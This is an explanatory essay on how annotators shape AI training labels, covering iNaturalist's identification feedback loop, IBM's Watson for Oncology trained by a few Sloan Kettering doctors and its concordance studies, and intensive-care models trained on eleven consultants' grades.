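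But making many identifications does not in itself make someone an authority like Eiseman. In December 2025, iNaturalist surveyed nearly 2,500 people who had each made at least 2,000 identifications. Their most common reason for identifying was to learn and become a better naturalist, ahead of ensuring that the data are accurate, according to WA Naturalists' Club's *iNaturalist in Action*, though people can do both.

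Specialists also choose what to work on, so a group of organisms without an enthusiastic specialist may wait years for names. This is selective documentation, as in the invented repair archive. Where a handful of people name nearly everything in a genus, their habits can become the site's standard. One commenter on an iNaturalist (2024) post worried about genera in which a few confident users identify photographs to species while others believe the pictures support only the genus. That would be a level bias, and a model trained on the labels would learn to be equally confident.

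### How a wrong suggestion could become a training label

Suppose someone photographs a tropical snail that is missing from the model's list of species. The model suggests a similar-looking European species, and the observer accepts the suggestion. A second user, who does not know the local snails either, agrees. The record is now research grade, and its photographs may be used to train the next model under the European name. That model would then be slightly more likely to make the same suggestion.

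A standard test of the model might not reveal the problem. iNaturalist compares the model's suggestions with the names on research-grade observations that were not used to train the model. iNaturalist's *Some thoughts on ML accuracy* says that a suggestion counts as correct if it agrees with the community and incorrect otherwise. A staff reply in the forum thread *Identification Quality On iNaturalist* confirms that there is no separate expert standard. iNaturalist's *New Computer Vision Model (v2.16) with over 1,000 new species!* (2024) reports that version 2.16 scored 90.7% on such a test. Any mistake that the model shares with the community raises that score, just as shared errors inflated the measured accuracy in Reidsma and Carletta's simulations.

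Rosa, Cavallari and Salvador provide direct evidence for the first half of the loop in *iNaturalist as a tool in the study of tropical molluscs* (2022). They reviewed all 4,983 observations of land snails and slugs from Brazil and reported that the model typically suggested European or North American taxa, that users validated some of these misidentifications, and that an error with many supporters was nearly impossible to correct. But they did not publish a count of such errors or test whether a later version of the model had learned them.

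iNaturalist itself has described the feedback as an advantage. iNaturalist's *Vision Suggestion Updates* (2017) explains that when someone chooses a suggestion that "ends up being wrong", the result becomes new training data. That is true if somebody notices. The corrected photograph then teaches the model about precisely the kind of picture it had misjudged. Corrections can also shrink the model's list: the January 2026 post reports that species drop out when users fix misidentifications and too few observations remain. So the same route carries both errors and corrections back to the model, and much depends on whether the second person looks independently.

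Campbell and colleagues found that later identifiers relied on the model much less than the first one did. This is the best evidence against a strong feedback loop, but the software's record of who used a suggestion doesn't always show who needed it. Several experienced users, commenting on the accuracy experiments, said that they select the model's suggestion to avoid typing a name they already know, which makes experts look more dependent on the model than they are. The record can also understate dependence, because someone who agrees with the first identification without checking it can repeat the model's answer without consulting the model.

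iNaturalist's *Vision Model Updates* reports how often identifications chosen from the model's suggestions still stood, and how often users had withdrawn them or the community disagreed. After one update, identifications of flies and spiders seemed to stand slightly more often. But an identification can stand because it is right or because nobody qualified has checked it, and the second explanation is quite plausible for obscure flies. No study appears to have followed wrong identifications through a full cycle of suggestion, confirmation and retraining, so the size of the effect is unknown.

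### How often the names are right

In an early test, iNaturalist compared 1,156 expert identifications with the names the observations had just before the experts identified them (*Identification Quality Experiment Update*, 2017). The experts agreed with the existing name or made it more precise in 88% of cases, and proposed a conflicting one in 8%.

A regular series of experiments began in 2024. Staff draw a random sample of observations, invite experienced users to identify them again, and treat the new answers as correct. The results for research-grade records have been consistently good:

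| Experiment | Sample | Research-grade result |
|---|---|---|
| First, early 2024 | 1,000 | 95% correct |
| Second, February 2024 | 1,000 | 97% correct |
| Third, March 2024 | 10,000 | 95% correct |
| Fourth, May 2024 | not given here | 95% correct |
| Cited in the *Guidelines* | not given here | 1% wrong, 8% uncertain |

iNaturalist (2024) also estimated, in the second experiment, that 79% of the observations still waiting for enough identifications had correct names. This matters for the model because training does not require research grade.

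The estimate's weak point is its choice of validators. According to iNaturalist's *We estimate the accuracy of Research Grade observations to be 95% correct!*, a candidate validator needed at least three "improving" identifications, which made a name more precise and had the community's support. Identifications of a user's own observations counted. Validators therefore qualified through the agreement of the community whose work they checked, and they could see the existing names as they worked. If the regular identifiers of a group of organisms share a mistaken habit, they will also confirm each other's errors during validation. iNaturalist acknowledged that some users distrusted the validators and asked for ideas on how to vet them at this scale.

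A more independent check had a similar result. White, Soltis and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying error in occurrence data*, used the identification keys in a regional flora to check research-grade iNaturalist photographs of ten plant families in the southeastern United States, along with images of pressed specimens from herbaria (botanical collections). They found errors in 1.3% of the iNaturalist records and 3.3% of the specimens, although they had expected iNaturalist to do worse. They could not settle about 14% of each from the images. The check was not blind, because the software displayed the existing name next to each picture, but it did not depend on iNaturalist's own identifiers.

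Both checks work best for species and places that iNaturalist already covers well. White and colleagues studied a well-documented region, and a random sample from iNaturalist consists largely of common species in well-covered places. In the 10,000-record experiment, only 81% of research-grade records of common European fungi were correct, with a margin from 68% to 91%. In the sixth version of the experiment, which users discussed in 2026, taxa with 100 or fewer observations were the least likely to be named correctly, and North America had the best results of any continent. Average accuracy can therefore be 95% even if labels are much less accurate for some of the species people most want help with.

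### Foreign names in Brazil and missing names in Canada

Brazil has just over 700 native species of land snail and slug. After Rosa and colleagues revised the identifications, the Brazilian observations on iNaturalist covered 185 species, including introduced ones, so more than 500 native species had no identified Brazilian observation. Six of the ten most observed species were introduced. Under the present rule of 60 observations, a model could learn to identify the garden pests but could not name most of the native species.

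One remedy is to use the photograph's location. Around 2021, iNaturalist's *New Computer Vision Model* announced that the default suggestions would leave out species not known to occur nearby, and reported better accuracy outside North America. Since 2023, a second model has used existing observations to estimate where each species is likely to occur. If any visually similar species are expected nearby, users see only those at first.

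This works against a species that has just arrived. Charron, Julien and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating key drivers influencing AI-based detection and identification of plants*, tested it with 402 photographs of seven invasive plants that are absent from Canada or very rare there. They uploaded each picture to iNaturalist with no location, with the location set to Ontario, and with it set to Ottawa. Each time they recorded only the first suggestion. These are the error rates for three of the plants and for all seven combined:

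| Plant | No location | Ontario | Ottawa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kudzu | 8.7% | 67.4% | 100% |
| Purple viper's bugloss | 18.2% | 31.8% | 100% |
| Silverleaf nightshade | 7.5% | 17.5% | 67.5% |
| All seven species | 13.4% | 62.9% | 93.8% |

The photographs were the same in every column, so the model could recognise most of these plants, but the location setting hid the correct answer. For 61 plants already established around Ottawa, the setting made no significant difference. The tests were run in 2023 and 2024, and iNaturalist has released several models since, but the trade-off is likely to remain in some form because a filter that removes implausible foreign species will also remove real newcomers.

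Users can get around it by asking for suggestions that are not expected nearby, which one researcher found mostly accurate. A user who does not know about the option may accept the name of a familiar local species. If others confirm that name, the newly arrived species also stays off the map that determines what is expected. Brian Van Hezewijk observed the bugloss in Canada once and probably identified it without the model. He sent dried flowers to the Canadian Food Inspection Agency, which confirmed the species.

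### Too few identifiers or too few photographs

Very uneven photography may contribute to these failures, along with the reliance on about 2,000 people for most identifications. Mason and colleagues found that 55.9% of iNaturalist's observations came from North America. In early 2022, New Zealand had more observations than India. More experts would not help a model learn to identify a snail that nobody had photographed. iNaturalist's *Why can't computer vision identify my photo correctly?* says that the suggestions are most accurate where the platform is most active, which could reflect a shortage of either photographs or identifiers elsewhere.

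A shortage of experts and uneven photographic coverage usually occur together. Rosa and colleagues describe Brazil's few mollusc experts as too overloaded to spend much time on the site, while most photographs came from around the big cities and favoured large or colourful species. For some grasses, more identifiers would not help, because an ordinary photograph doesn't show the features that separate the species. Charron and colleagues point to two barnyard grasses that differ in a line of minute hairs, visible only with a strong lens and some dissection.

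*Is conservation AI ready?* (Paez Salamanca, November 2026) measured the combined effect by testing GPT-5.2 on 10,000 research-grade photographs of Colombian vertebrates. GPT-5.2 is a general-purpose OpenAI model, since replaced by newer versions; the study did not test iNaturalist's own system. The prompt gave Colombia as the location and required a species name even when the model was unsure. GPT-5.2 named the exact species in 9.5% of cases, ranging from 2.6% for amphibians to 18.9% for reptiles. Accuracy was generally higher for species with more research-grade records worldwide, and versions of Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini showed a similar pattern.

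The direction of this result is more trustworthy than the fitted figures. The main curve predicts 41% accuracy for mammals with some of the fewest records, yet the model was right on only 17.2% of all the mammal photographs, which is hard to reconcile with accuracy that rises with the number of records. The study also cannot separate the effect of photographers from that of identifiers, because a research-grade record requires both. A frog species may have few such records because people rarely see it or because nobody can identify it from the photographs.

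When biologists split one species into two, old photographs of the new species keep the old name until someone relabels them. Paez Salamanca gives the example of a porcupine described in 2025, which ChatGPT identified by its old name. Among mammals and reptiles, ChatGPT did worse on more recently described species, even after an adjustment for the number of records. Outdated labels may be part of the reason, but recently described species may also be harder to tell apart.

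The closest thing to an experiment on the effect of identifiers alone comes from Western Australia, where experts worked through photographs already on the site. Botany One's *The wisdom of green thumbed crowds brings expertise to Western Australia* reports that research-grade observations increased by 250%. The experts brought more than 5,000 records up to research grade and refined over 2,400 coarse identifications to species. The photographs had not changed, so the site had been short of people who could identify the species in them.

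That project measured the labels, not the model's later suggestions, and no study appears to have isolated the effect of scarce identifiers on the advice users receive. Researchers could do so with a fairly simple comparison. They could train one model on the Western Australian photographs with the names they had before the experts arrived and another on the same photographs with the revised names, then test both on plants that botanists had identified from specimens.

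## Watson for Oncology: cancer advice taught by one hospital's doctors

Watson for Oncology was an IBM program that recommended cancer treatments. IBM chose the experts who trained it, and all of them worked at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. The company made a deal with the hospital in 2012 to train the program and began selling it in Asia a few years later.

The fullest account of the training is *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, an investigation by the medical news site STAT that Scientific American republished. STAT published it in September 2017. A note at the end of the Scientific American version gives the original date as September 2016, but the article describes events from 2017.

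### How opinions became recommendations

About two dozen Sloan Kettering doctors decided which facts about a patient the program should consider and which treatments it should recommend. For breast cancer, the list of facts had 270 entries, including family history, other illnesses and earlier treatments, according to Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions*. The doctors sorted the possible treatments into three categories, which the program displayed as "recommended" in green, "for consideration" in orange and "not recommended" in red.

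STAT's reporters sat in on a training session for bladder cancer, where three oncologists, specialising in surgery, radiation and drug treatment, met with five IBM engineers. The doctors had to decide what Watson should recommend when a cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon, Tim Donahue, said that removing the bladder seldom cured such patients and had not, in his experience, helped them live longer. The group also considered more chemotherapy combined with radiation. Marisa Kollmeier, the radiation oncologist, said that without a trial it was hard to know whether a treatment belonged in green. The program needed a colour anyway, so the doctors chose one and went on to the next scenario.

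When Watson showed a treatment in green, it could mean either that a large trial supported the treatment or that a few specialists in New York preferred it. A doctor at another hospital could not see how weak the evidence was. Several studies of Watson nevertheless describe green as the colour for treatments with strong evidence.

Watson also searched medical journals, but only for articles to display next to recommendations it had already made based on what the doctors taught it. Taewoo Kang, a South Korean breast surgeon, noticed that the articles did not always match the recommendations. Watson sometimes recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy drug, for a patient whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes, and supported this with a study of patients whose cancer had spread there.

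The doctors labelled each training case with the treatment they preferred, and the training did not use patients' outcomes. The preferred treatment was not necessarily the one after which similar patients had lived longest. If the doctors chose an operation too often, Watson would learn to recommend it too often, however many cases they labelled. Deborah DiSanzo, the head of IBM Watson Health, nevertheless told STAT that "the bias is taken out by the sheer amount of data we have". IBM later said she had meant Watson in general. The claim was wrong for Watson for Oncology, because the millions of articles did not determine its recommendations.

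### IBM's internal slides

A year later, STAT obtained parts of two presentations that Andrew Norden, then deputy chief health officer of IBM Watson Health, had given in June and July 2017. STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) reports that, according to the July slides, only one or two doctors had trained the system for each type of cancer. They used "synthetic" cases, meaning patients they had invented. The number of cases ranged from 635 for lung cancer to 106 for ovarian cancer, and IBM had chosen these numbers "without statistical input".

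The labeling was therefore even more concentrated than the figure of two dozen doctors suggests. If one doctor labels all the cases for a cancer, there is no second opinion to compare with that doctor's habits. Nigam Shah, a Stanford professor of biomedical data science, said customers thought they were getting the consensus of the whole hospital but were getting that of a small subset.

According to the same slides, some of the hospital's recommendations departed from those of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), whose guidelines many American oncologists follow. Some customers were therefore objecting to the hospital's own preferences as well as to American practice. In one example, Watson recommended chemotherapy with bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. The drug carries a warning that it can cause fatal bleeding. Sloan Kettering said it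 believed the example came from system testing and did not involve a real patient, and the slides contained no reports of harm to patients.

IBM called the report "not an accurate or timely representation" (Morris, 2018, *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM's Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds*). The company said it had released 11 updates in the previous year, some adding national guidelines, and that 230 hospitals were using its cancer and genomics products. Sloan Kettering said the criticism in the slides reflected a robust development process.

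The hospital also defended the invented cases. It had started with real patients' records in 2014, but IBM decided that invented cases would work better, because old records reflect old standards of care and show only the treatments those patients received. This argument is reasonable, and real records would also have reproduced the hospital's generally affluent mix of patients. But invented cases contain only what whoever wrote them thought to include, and the same one or two doctors still had to label them. Jonathan Chen, also of Stanford, wanted evidence that the cases resembled real patients.

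### Agreement in Copenhagen, Ulaanbaatar and Bengaluru

Hospitals outside the United States usually tested Watson by measuring its *concordance*, the share of cases in which its advice matched the local experts' decision. In many hospitals, those experts were a *tumour board*, a group of specialists who discuss each patient and agree on a treatment.

Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen tested Watson on 31 virtual patients and decided not to buy it. The study was not published, but Tupasela and Di Nucci (2020) interviewed people involved for *Concordance as evidence in the Watson for Oncology decision-support system*. Watson's advice fully matched Danish practice for about 33% of the patients, was somewhat similar for another third and was completely different for the rest. Even if the patients were a random sample, there were so few that the true rate of full agreement could be anywhere from about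 19% to 50%.

The Danish doctors thought Watson gave too much weight to American studies, some of which they would have disregarded. They trusted Nordic studies more, partly because Nordic cancer registries cover whole populations. This preference may be well founded, but it is also local, and the test could not show which group's patients would have done better.

A South Korean team reported at a 2017 conference that the country's national insurance system did not cover the treatment Watson most often recommended for breast cancer. The treatment may have been medically sound, but many patients could not have afforded it.

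UB Songdo Hospital in the Mongolian capital, Ulaanbaatar, had no cancer specialists, and its doctors followed Watson's suggestions almost 100% of the time. The figure comes from Nan Chen, who managed the Watson programme at Bumrungrad International Hospital in Thailand and whose company owned most of the Mongolian hospital. It reflects obedience more than agreement, because the doctors lacked the expertise to form an independent opinion. The patients may well have benefited, since generalists with little cancer training would otherwise have chosen their treatment. But nobody there was likely to notice if a recommendation reflected one New York doctor's habit. Waintraub, Norden and colleagues separately tested how much novice and expert oncologists defer to such advice.

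The best-known success was at Manipal Hospitals in Bengaluru, India, where Watson agreed with the tumour board in 93% of 638 breast cancer cases. *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* (Aikemu, Xue and colleagues, 2021) reports 91% agreement for 250 patients at Ruijin Hospital in Shanghai, where neither Watson's operators nor the tumour board knew what the other had chosen.

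*A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled nine studies with 2,463 patients from China, India and South Korea. It reports overall concordance of 81.52% among the 1,807 patients with the necessary data, but its breakdown by cancer stage adds up to 1,522 concordant cases, or 84%. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026) found 26 Watson studies, with concordance ranging from 23.2% to 95.83%.

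Both ends of that range come from small groups. In the highest result, Watson's advice matched the doctors' for 23 of 24 Chinese patients with ovarian cancer, so one more disagreement would have lowered the figure by four percentage points. In the same study, its advice matched for only 11.9% of 42 stomach cancer patients, so results could vary widely within one country. Ovarian cancer also had the fewest training cases in IBM's slides, so a shortage of cases does not seem to explain low concordance.

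The lowest figure comes from a study of 95 South Korean breast cancer patients, and missing information may have caused much of the disagreement. When the researchers added results from a test of gene activity in the tumour, Watson's specificity, or how often it correctly ruled something out, rose from 21.4% to 80%.

### How a study can raise its concordance

Concordance depends heavily on what a study counts as a match. The Indian study's 93% combines the 62% of cases in which the board chose a treatment Watson "recommended" with the 31% in which it chose one Watson listed "for consideration". *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2019) found 41.5% agreement for 65 Korean stomach cancer patients when only "recommended" treatments counted, and 87.7% when those "for consideration" counted too. In the meta-analysis, concordance was 52.74%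 when only "recommended" treatments counted.

The broader definition is defensible, because doctors often have several reasonable options. But it also raises the score of a system that lists many treatments. If doctors picked at random from ten treatments and Watson listed six of them as acceptable, concordance would be 60%. Unlike kappa, a plain percentage does not correct for agreement by chance.

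Leaving out difficult patients also raises the reported concordance rate. *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports 54.5% concordance for 235 stomach cancer patients in Qingdao, China, after excluding 63 others whose cases Watson did not cover. Watson would have given doctors no usable advice about those 63 patients, and counting them as failures lowers the rate to 43%.

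Some doctors also reconsidered their decisions. At Manipal, agreement with the board's original choices was 73%, according to IBM's blog, and rose to 93% after the board reviewed cases again. If a board reviews only the disagreements, the rate can only go up, though a second review can be fair because standards of care may have changed since the first decision. Enrico Coiera, a physician and informatics researcher, lists other conditions behind the 93% (Coiera (2018), in *Journal Review*): staff from one hospital read that hospital's own records, extracted the data in the form Watson needed and left out certain breast cancers.

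IBM knew about such weaknesses. According to Norden's slides, the company's concordance studies were "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely", and a rigorous study could be embarrassing or damage the business now that the product was on sale.

### What concordance can show

Even a perfectly designed concordance study cannot show whether patients got the best treatment. Tupasela and Di Nucci illustrate this with four scenarios:

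| | Watson's advice is good | Watson's advice is poor |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctors' choice is good** | They agree, and Watson adds little | They disagree, and following Watson does harm |
| **Doctors' choice is poor** | They disagree, and following Watson helps | They agree, and both are wrong |

The table is slightly simplified, since two good treatments can differ. A concordance rate gives the share of cases in which Watson and the doctors agree, but not how those cases divide between the top left and bottom right. Tupasela and Di Nucci point out that agreement on poor treatments would falsely reassure both the doctors and the developers.

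Concordance does put a limit on how different the two can be. Suppose Watson and the doctors each name one treatment, and one treatment is best for each patient. One side can be right where the other is wrong only if they disagree, so

difference between their success rates ≤ 1 − concordance.

At 93% concordance, Watson could be at most seven percentage points better or worse than the doctors, compared with up to 67 points at 33% concordance. High concordance is therefore reassuring if the local doctors are known to be good, but it also means they can learn little from Watson. A Dutch company working with IBM told STAT it cared less about agreement than about whether Watson's advice would challenge doctors' thinking.

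Some studies looked at survival. In Qingdao, patients whose treatment matched Watson's advice lived an average of 30.0 months, compared with 16.4 months for the others. The difference persisted after Tian and colleagues adjusted for stage and two characteristics of the tumour, but they found no significant difference among patients with stage IV cancer. Patients in Shanghai also lived longer if their treatment matched, but Aikemu and colleagues thought the others had probably done worse because they were older and had more complicated disease. Doctors often depart from standard treatment because a patient is unusual, so these results do not show that following Watson's advice would have helped anyone live longer.

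### Trainers' preferences, local drugs and old advice

Low concordance could reflect the preferences of Watson's trainers, but it could also have more ordinary causes. Sometimes a single missing drug explained much of it. Zhou and colleagues cite an estimate of this kind for lung cancer in China, Tian and colleagues give one for stomach cancer, and Wu and colleagues describe what happened in South Korea when insurance coverage changed:

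| Patients | Concordance | Change | Concordance after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer, China | 65.8% | Watson also offers two drugs used in China | 93.2% (estimate) |
| Stomach cancer, Qingdao | 54.5% | Watson also offers one drug combination common in China | 77.9% (estimate) |
| Metastatic colorectal cancer, South Korea | 64.2% | Insurance begins to cover newer drugs, but Watson still favours older ones | 20.3% (observed) |

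In the South Korean case, the doctors changed their practice and Watson was not updated to match. Choosing better trainers would not have prevented this unless they also updated the system in time. Updates were slow even in New York. Mark Kris, the hospital's lead trainer, said that treatment guidelines for metastatic lung cancer had changed within a week of a conference presentation, and that Watson could not be changed that quickly. The studies are also hard to compare because new versions were frequent and many studies do not report which version they tested.

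The missing Chinese drug combination is harder to classify. It contains S-1, a drug that doctors routinely use for stomach cancer in China and South Korea but not in the United States. New York doctors had little reason to include the combination, which left a gap in *annotator coverage*, or how well the annotators together span the cases, places, specialties and opinions that will come up when the system is used. A more diverse group of New York doctors would probably have left the same gap, but one stomach cancer specialist from Seoul could have filled it.

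Choi and colleagues list the reasons for all 38 cases in which the Korean doctors' choice was not among Watson's "recommended" treatments. In 19, the doctors chose S-1 alone after surgery, while Watson recommended other treatments. In another 11, the doctors chose different drugs from Watson's for metastatic cancer with a particular tumour marker, partly because Korean insurance did not cover Watson's suggestions. Three patients could not afford the recommended drug, three wanted to join a clinical trial, and two had medical histories that Watson had not taken into account. Differences in practice were the most common reason, but local habit is hard to separate from insurance, because doctors get used to prescribing what insurers cover.

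Advice that departed from American guidelines as well as local ones would be the clearest evidence that the trainers had skewed Watson. Wu and colleagues report on a study of 1,977 Chinese breast cancer patients in which Watson and the doctors agreed in 56% of cases. The doctors attributed 33% of the disagreements, or about one patient in seven, to Watson's inconsistency with NCCN guidelines. They attributed 48% to their own clinical judgement, 11% to treatments unavailable in China and 8% to treatments missing from Watson. These are the doctors' explanations, and some of the inconsistent advice may have been out of date. In Shanghai, Watson did not offer cetuximab to some patients with metastatic rectal cancer, although NCCN guidelines supported it. Aikemu and colleagues suspected that Sloan Kettering's treatment strategy was the reason.

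Suwanvecho and colleagues included only cases where Watson's suggestion was available in Thailand, so unavailability could not explain why doctors chose differently. A panel of oncologists at Bumrungrad judged 313 pairs of treatments, each made up of Watson's suggestion and the treatment a doctor at the hospital had chosen. When the two differed, the panel did not know which was Watson's. It found only Watson's option unacceptable in 47 pairs, only the doctor's in 19, and both in 28. In another 32 pairs, it found both acceptable but one better, preferring Watson's 18 times and the doctor's 14.

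Availability therefore cannot explain everything, although cost influenced some of the panel's judgements. The panel defined "acceptable" as consistent with the hospital's own practice, which gave the doctors an advantage. Even so, it rejected 47 of their 313 treatments (15%), compared with 24% of Watson's. IBM paid for the study, which makes Watson's worse result somewhat more credible.

Local doctors could also correct the system. The Shanghai team told IBM in March 2017 that Watson should not recommend chemotherapy after surgery to patients over 80, and IBM made the change that month. Other suggestions took longer or were still pending when the study ended. Concordance rose in most treatment groups as IBM updated the system. The updates probably made Watson more useful in Shanghai, but the later figures partly measure how well it had been adjusted to match the preferences of the doctors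 testing it.

### The case for deliberate bias

Andrew Seidman, who led the bladder cancer session, acknowledged that the hospital's preferences shaped the advice, calling this "a very unapologetic bias". In his view, the experience of doctors who have treated thousands of patients is the next best thing to randomised trials, and a doctor who rarely sees a particular cancer could benefit from it. He said the hospital relied on its own judgement only where evidence was lacking.

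This is a serious argument, because a patient without a relevant trial still needs treatment. A program that recommended only what trials had proved would be least helpful where a generalist most needs help. The argument works best for a hospital like the one in Ulaanbaatar, where the alternative was a doctor with little cancer training, and is much weaker in Copenhagen, where experienced specialists had reached different conclusions. Specialists also tend to disagree most about treatment after a first therapy has failed. Evidence is scarce there, so the trainers' preferences have the most influence on questions where other experts are least likely to share them.

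A doctor's experience is also less reliable than Seidman's comparison suggests. A trial compares similar patients who received different treatments, while a doctor mostly sees how patients did after the treatment they were given. Sloan Kettering's doctors may have drawn the right lessons from their experience, but Watson's training included no patient outcomes to check those lessons against.

Users could have judged the bias for themselves if they had been told about it, but some did not know it existed. At Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, a doctor described Watson to patients as "a worldwide consultation". One of Norden's proposals was to base the recommendations on standard guidelines, adapt them to each location, and let Sloan Kettering mark where its own approach differed. A doctor in Mongolia could then have knowingly followed the hospital's preference, and a doctor in Denmark could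 have ignored it. It is unclear whether IBM ever adopted this proposal.

### What became of the product

In 2022, IBM sold much of its health business to the investment firm Francisco Partners, which named the new company Merative. Medtech Insight's *IBM Divests Watson Health Assets To Focus On Cloud And AI Businesses* lists three of the products sold, and Watson for Oncology is not one of them.

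Researchers have since tested general-purpose language models such as ChatGPT on cancer treatment decisions. Wu and colleagues found 15 such studies, all of which judged the models' advice by how well it matched a tumour board's.

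## Eleven intensive care consultants and the eleven models trained on their labels

Only one or two doctors trained Watson for Oncology for each type of cancer, so nobody can tell how its advice would have changed with different trainers. Sylolypavan and colleagues could compare trainers in intensive care because eleven consultants (senior hospital doctors) at the Queen Elizabeth University Hospital in Glasgow had each graded the same patients. The researchers trained one model on each consultant's labels and ran all eleven on patients from another hospital.

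### Sixty patients, each graded eleven times

The training data consisted of 60 hourly snapshots, chosen at random from 80,291 in the Glasgow hospital's records. Each snapshot contained six numbers: the doses of adrenaline and noradrenaline (drugs that raise blood pressure), the oxygen in the air the patient was breathing, the oxygen in the patient's blood, the average blood pressure and the heart rate. The consultants graded how ill each patient was on a scale from A (near-normal readings with hardly any support) to E (extreme readings, probably despite a lot of support).

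Agreement on these 60 cases was 0.383 by Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators. Such figures are not unusual in medicine. Sylolypavan and colleagues cite 0.34 for pathologists judging certain breast lesions and 0.28 for psychiatrists diagnosing major depression.

The models were random forests, which combine the answers of many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the readings. Other algorithms gave comparable results.

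For the test, the researchers took 2,600 snapshots of intensive care patients in Bern, Switzerland. Half came from the last hour before a patient left intensive care alive, usually for an ordinary ward, and half from the last hour before a patient died there. The Bern records had no grades from A to E, so the researchers assumed A was the right answer for a patient about to leave and E for a patient about to die. B, C and D always counted as wrong.

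The average kappa between pairs of models was 0.255, and individual pairs ranged from −0.01, which is no better than chance, to 0.48. The models' Fleiss' kappa, which is the figure comparable with the consultants' 0.383, was 0.236, so the models agreed even less than the consultants had. The small training set may account for part of the drop. A model trained on 60 patients must make predictions for many kinds of patient that were not in its training data, and two models' predictions for those patients can differ even where their consultants would have agreed.

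### What the models would have advised

The researchers scored the models by F1, which combines two measures. *Precision* is the share of patients with a given label who really belong under it. *Recall* is the share of patients belonging under a label who actually get it. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

In this test, the researchers pooled the counts for all labels before calculating F1. Each wrong answer then lowers precision and recall equally, because it adds a patient to one group and leaves the same patient out of another, so F1 equals the share of correct answers. For instance, the model trained on consultant C2's labels was right about 1,064 discharges and 239 deaths out of 2,600 answers, which gives an F1 of 1,303 / 2,600 = 0.501.

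They also measured how well a model could reproduce its own consultant's grades, which they call *learnability*. They split the 60 cases into five groups, trained a model on four of them and had it predict the consultant's grades in the fifth. They repeated this until they had predictions for all five groups.

| Consultant | Learnability | Discharges recognised (of 1,300) | Deaths recognised (of 1,300) | F1 in Bern |
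|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.700 | 1,070 | 34 | 0.425 |
| C2 | 0.717 | 1,064 | 239 | 0.501 |
| C8 | 0.767 | 970 | 7 | 0.376 |
| C3 | 0.617 | 967 | 19 | 0.379 |
| C7 | 0.550 | 900 | 0 | 0.346 |
| C9 | 0.517 | 556 | 354 | 0.350 |
| C6 | 0.600 | 375 | 9 | 0.148 |
| C1 | 0.567 | 337 | 229 | 0.218 |
| C11 | 0.500 | 329 | 213 | 0.208 |
| C5 | 0.583 | 308 | 207 | 0.198 |
| C10 | 0.650 | 156 | 320 | 0.183 |

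Suppose a hospital treated an A as a sign that a patient could move to an ordinary ward. C4's model would have flagged 82% of the patients who did leave alive, while C10's would have flagged only 12%. The patients, the readings and the algorithm were the same, so the difference came from the labels.

Much of this variation looks like level bias, where some consultants are stricter overall than others. C10's model recognised few discharges but 320 deaths, while C4's recognised only 34 deaths. Strictness can't explain all of it, because C2's model recognised many discharges and a fair number of deaths, and C6's recognised few of either. Consultants also differed in how often they used the ends of the scale. C2 gave an E to six of the 60 patients and C8 to one, so C8's model had a single example from which to learn what a dying patient looks like.

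The consultants also seem to have weighed the readings differently. To assign an A, C4's model relied most on noradrenaline, C2's relied most on oxygen, and C10's relied on both. These differences are a likely source of pattern noise.

These scores are poor in absolute terms. A program that gave every patient an A would score exactly 0.5, and only C2's model beat that, by three patients. Sylolypavan and colleagues acknowledge the weak performance and suggest several causes, including the small training set and the small number of variables.

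The gap between C4 and C10 also depends heavily on counting only an A as a discharge. A patient can reasonably leave intensive care with a B, and the consultants had graded illness, not readiness to leave. A second test, which shows how much this matters, used simpler models, each a single decision tree, and 1,064 Bern patients with a snapshot for each of their last five hours. The researchers turned the grades into numbers from 1 to 5 and averaged them for each patient, giving the later hours more weight.

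When only an average of exactly 1 counted as a discharge, C4's model identified 260 discharges and C10's identified 43. When any average up to 3 counted, they identified 394 and 352. C10's model had apparently placed most of these patients at the healthier end of the scale, but not at an average of exactly 1. The looser cut-off removed most of the difference without any new labels. It did not do the same for deaths, of which C4's model identified 63 and C10's 131.

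### Deferring to a super expert

A common remedy for disagreement is to trust the most senior doctor, either to provide all the labels or to adjudicate when others disagree. Sylolypavan and colleagues call such a person a "super expert". The labels were anonymous, so they did not know who was senior and could not test the idea directly. They reasoned that if super experts existed, the models trained on the most learnable labels should also perform best in Bern. The correlation between learnability and performance in Bern was 0.51, which they considered too weak to support the idea.

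This is weak evidence either way. With only eleven consultants, a correlation of 0.51 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.85. Learnability is also a questionable proxy for seniority, because a junior doctor who follows a simple rule can be very easy to predict. In the five-hour test, the correlation was 0.64 under the strict cut-off and −0.51 under the generous one.

*Human judgment error in the intensive care unit* cites a field study of 827 patients in which experienced physicians were not significantly better than medical students at predicting who would die. Intensive care doctors may not get the quick, clear feedback that would let them learn from experience.

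Adjudicators can also disagree, because they see the hardest cases. For *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) collected chatbots' answers to medical questions and had annotators mark the factual errors. They then sent 834 passages to adjudicators recruited online. Nearly all of these passages were disputed between annotators or between an annotator and a language model. Two medical experts independently judged 114 of them and gave the same verdict on 81%, but chance alone would produce about 80% agreement, because the experts found an error in nearly nine passages out of ten. Their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.05. A different adjudicator could therefore have produced a noticeably different set of final labels.

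*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) therefore recommends treating an adjudicator's label as one more expert opinion. That seems right for cases like these. An adjudicator can help by finding evidence that the first annotators missed, but that is a reason to trust the evidence more than the adjudicator's rank.

### Taking a vote

The other usual remedy is a majority vote. For each of the 60 patients, the researchers took the grade that most consultants had given and trained a model on those grades. The model scored 0.254 in Bern, worse than six of the eleven individual models.

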